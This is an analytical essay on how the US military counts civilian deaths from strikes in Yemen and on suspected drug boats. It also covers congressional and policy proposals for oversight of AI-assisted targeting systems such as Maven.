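The Pentagon still published its yearly report in August 2026. In it, the Pentagon accepted that one 2025 strike in Yemen killed 80 civilians at the port of Ras Isa and another killed 68 at a detention centre. The US has rarely admitted to so many deaths from a single attack. The Pentagon also accepted five deaths from a strike on Sanaa. Airwars had referred all three cases to the military, according to its *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

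Airwars recorded at least 224 civilian deaths in at least 30 incidents during that seven-week campaign. The share that the Pentagon accepted depends heavily on the unit of counting:

| | Airwars (minimum) | Accepted by the Pentagon | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians killed | 224 | 153 | 68% |
| Incidents | 30 | 3 | 10% |

The other 27 or so incidents killed fewer than three people each on average. Some of Airwars' reports may be wrong, and the military may have had good reasons for rejecting them. But measuring how often targeting goes wrong requires counting incidents, and the military accepted a far smaller share of incidents than of deaths.

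The admissions also provide little evidence about misidentification. Most of the people killed at Ras Isa worked at the port, which was the intended target, so identifying individuals more accurately might not have saved them.

### The boat strikes

None of these safeguards works well for the strikes on suspected drug boats, which began on September 2, 2025. The strikes had killed more than 200 people by July 2026, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Pentagon officials have acknowledged to Congress that they did not know the names of the dead. They may have had good intelligence about a boat's cargo or owners, but they have not published any.

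The JSOC approval chain began with a file on a person, whereas the target in these strikes is a boat. A crew watching from the air can easily be certain that the boat is present, but it is harder to judge whether everyone aboard is a legitimate target. A passenger, or a fisherman working off a debt, would look the same as a trafficker.

The Pentagon's casualty report for 2025 leaves out the boat campaign, so no official count could record anyone killed in it as a civilian. Just Security's *U.S. Boat Strike Campaign*, a list of questions for officials, maintains that the US is not legally in an armed conflict with the cartels. If that is right, all of the dead were civilians.

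Since May, the inspector general of the Department of War (DoW), the Pentagon's new name, has been evaluating how Southern Command, which runs the strikes, chooses targets (DoW Office of Inspector General, 2026). The evaluation could establish whether staff followed their procedures. To find out how often they were right, the inspectors would also need evidence about who was on the boats, most of which sank with the boats.

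### Proposals for AI in targeting

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on human control, was last revised in 2023. It requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", according to the Department of Defense's summary. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, complained to Congress that the phrase is undefined. An officer who spends 20 seconds checking that a target is male has exercised some judgment, but it is unclear whether that level is appropriate. The directive also concerns weapons, whereas Lavender reportedly only advised the people who used them.

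The executive branch can rewrite the directive without a vote, and Trump ordered an update by early September 2026. Responding to concerns about this, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the Pentagon should stop judging AI by whether a human is in the loop and ask how far people keep control of the whole process. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly said that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Minab strike supports their point, since human approval did not keep an outdated record from leading to a strike on a school.

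New rules are most likely to come through the yearly defence bill. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and a Senate committee had approved another. The House version would extend the directive to software that supports or recommends decisions about using force. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change" (*Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*). The extension would bring systems like Maven under the directive, but would not by itself give reviewers more time or better evidence.

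The Senate version would require training in how to question and override AI, testing under realistic conditions, and a repository of military AI failures. Training may help against automation bias, but an officer who knows how to override a recommendation still needs some reason to doubt it. The repository has the same weakness as the casualty files, because a failure enters it only after somebody notices. Just Security's analysis of the bills found that few specifically require reporting civilian harm, and that none deals with how to investigate harm that AI contributed to.

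A separate bipartisan bill would require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). This would help when an AI system invents or misreads evidence. It might not have helped at Minab, where the mistake was in the military's own database. A commander who checked the school against that database, a non-AI source, would have found the same wrong label. The second source has to be independent of the first, whether or not either one uses AI.

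Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill comes closest to requiring a measured error rate. It would allow the defense secretary to waive its ban on certain autonomous weapons only if their error rate did not exceed that of trained human operators. Testers can make this comparison for tanks. In early tests, Maven correctly identified 60% of them, against 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. The comparison is much harder for militants, because nobody has a reliable error rate for the humans either. The Senate's defense bill keeps Slotkin's ban but drops the waiver and, apparently, the error test.

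Matching the human error rate would also be a weak safeguard if the software greatly increased the number of targets. On the first day of the Iran war, the US reportedly selected ten times as many targets as it could have processed before Maven, so an unchanged error rate would have meant ten times as many mistakes.

Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the military to keep records relating to targeting decisions. If those records listed the software that contributed to each strike, officials could no longer say they had "no way of knowing" whether AI played a part, as they did when asked about the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq. Investigators could also compare strikes made with and without the software, though the records would not prevent a wrong strike.

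A commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus proposes a "civilian stop rule", under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would temporarily suspend an AI system's use in similar missions. The Minab strike would surely have triggered the rule, but a strike that killed two people in a remote valley probably would not. If the military decided which evidence was credible, it would also have a new reason to reject reports of civilian harm.

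Congress has had trouble learning how the military already uses AI. NOTUS's *House Defense Committee Leaders Don't Know How AI Is Being Used* reported that the committee's leaders did not know how the military was using AI in its strikes on Iran. In November, *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) set out what lawmakers should ask defence officials about AI in targeting and the protections against civilian harm. Such questions can expose a missing safeguard, such as software that does not check for outdated records. If the military has never measured an error rate, officials cannot provide one, but having to admit this under oath may make it harder for them to claim that the system is accurate.

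### The military's case for speed and secrecy

A force that finds targets faster can destroy a missile launcher before it fires or moves. Opponents are automating too, and Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that any policy must account for what they introduce. Speed matters most in missile defence, which the bipartisan bill exempts, because a crew may have only minutes. On the first day of a war, commanders also have good reason to hit many targets before the enemy scatters.

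The argument is much weaker for a building that has been on a list for ten years, because analysts could have rechecked it before the war began. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that a military that deliberately shortens the time for verifying targets cannot use lack of time as an excuse. According to a Pentagon official's sworn statement, quoted by Just Security, Maven helped forces use more than 2,000 munitions against 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about one target every three minutes. Many officers could share the work, so each target may have received more than three minutes of attention, but the Pentagon has not said how much.

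Secrecy also stops militants from learning the CIA's signatures and avoiding them, and it keeps details of an intercept from exposing an informant or a tapped phone. These are good reasons to keep criteria and individual files from the public, but they only weakly support withholding an overall error rate, because learning that four of 100 audited strikes hit the wrong people wouldn't help a militant hide. They give no reason to keep such figures from members of Congress with security clearances.

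Some officers have even argued that outside casualty counts help the enemy. In 2017 General Stephen Townsend, then commander of the coalition fighting ISIS, wrote that Airwars' assertions were often "unsupported by fact" and strengthened the group's hold on civilians. Armed groups do exploit civilian deaths, and some outside reports are wrong. But at Ras Isa, Airwars counted at least 84 dead and the Pentagon later accepted 80. The Pentagon's count for the Sanaa strike was higher than Airwars' original one.
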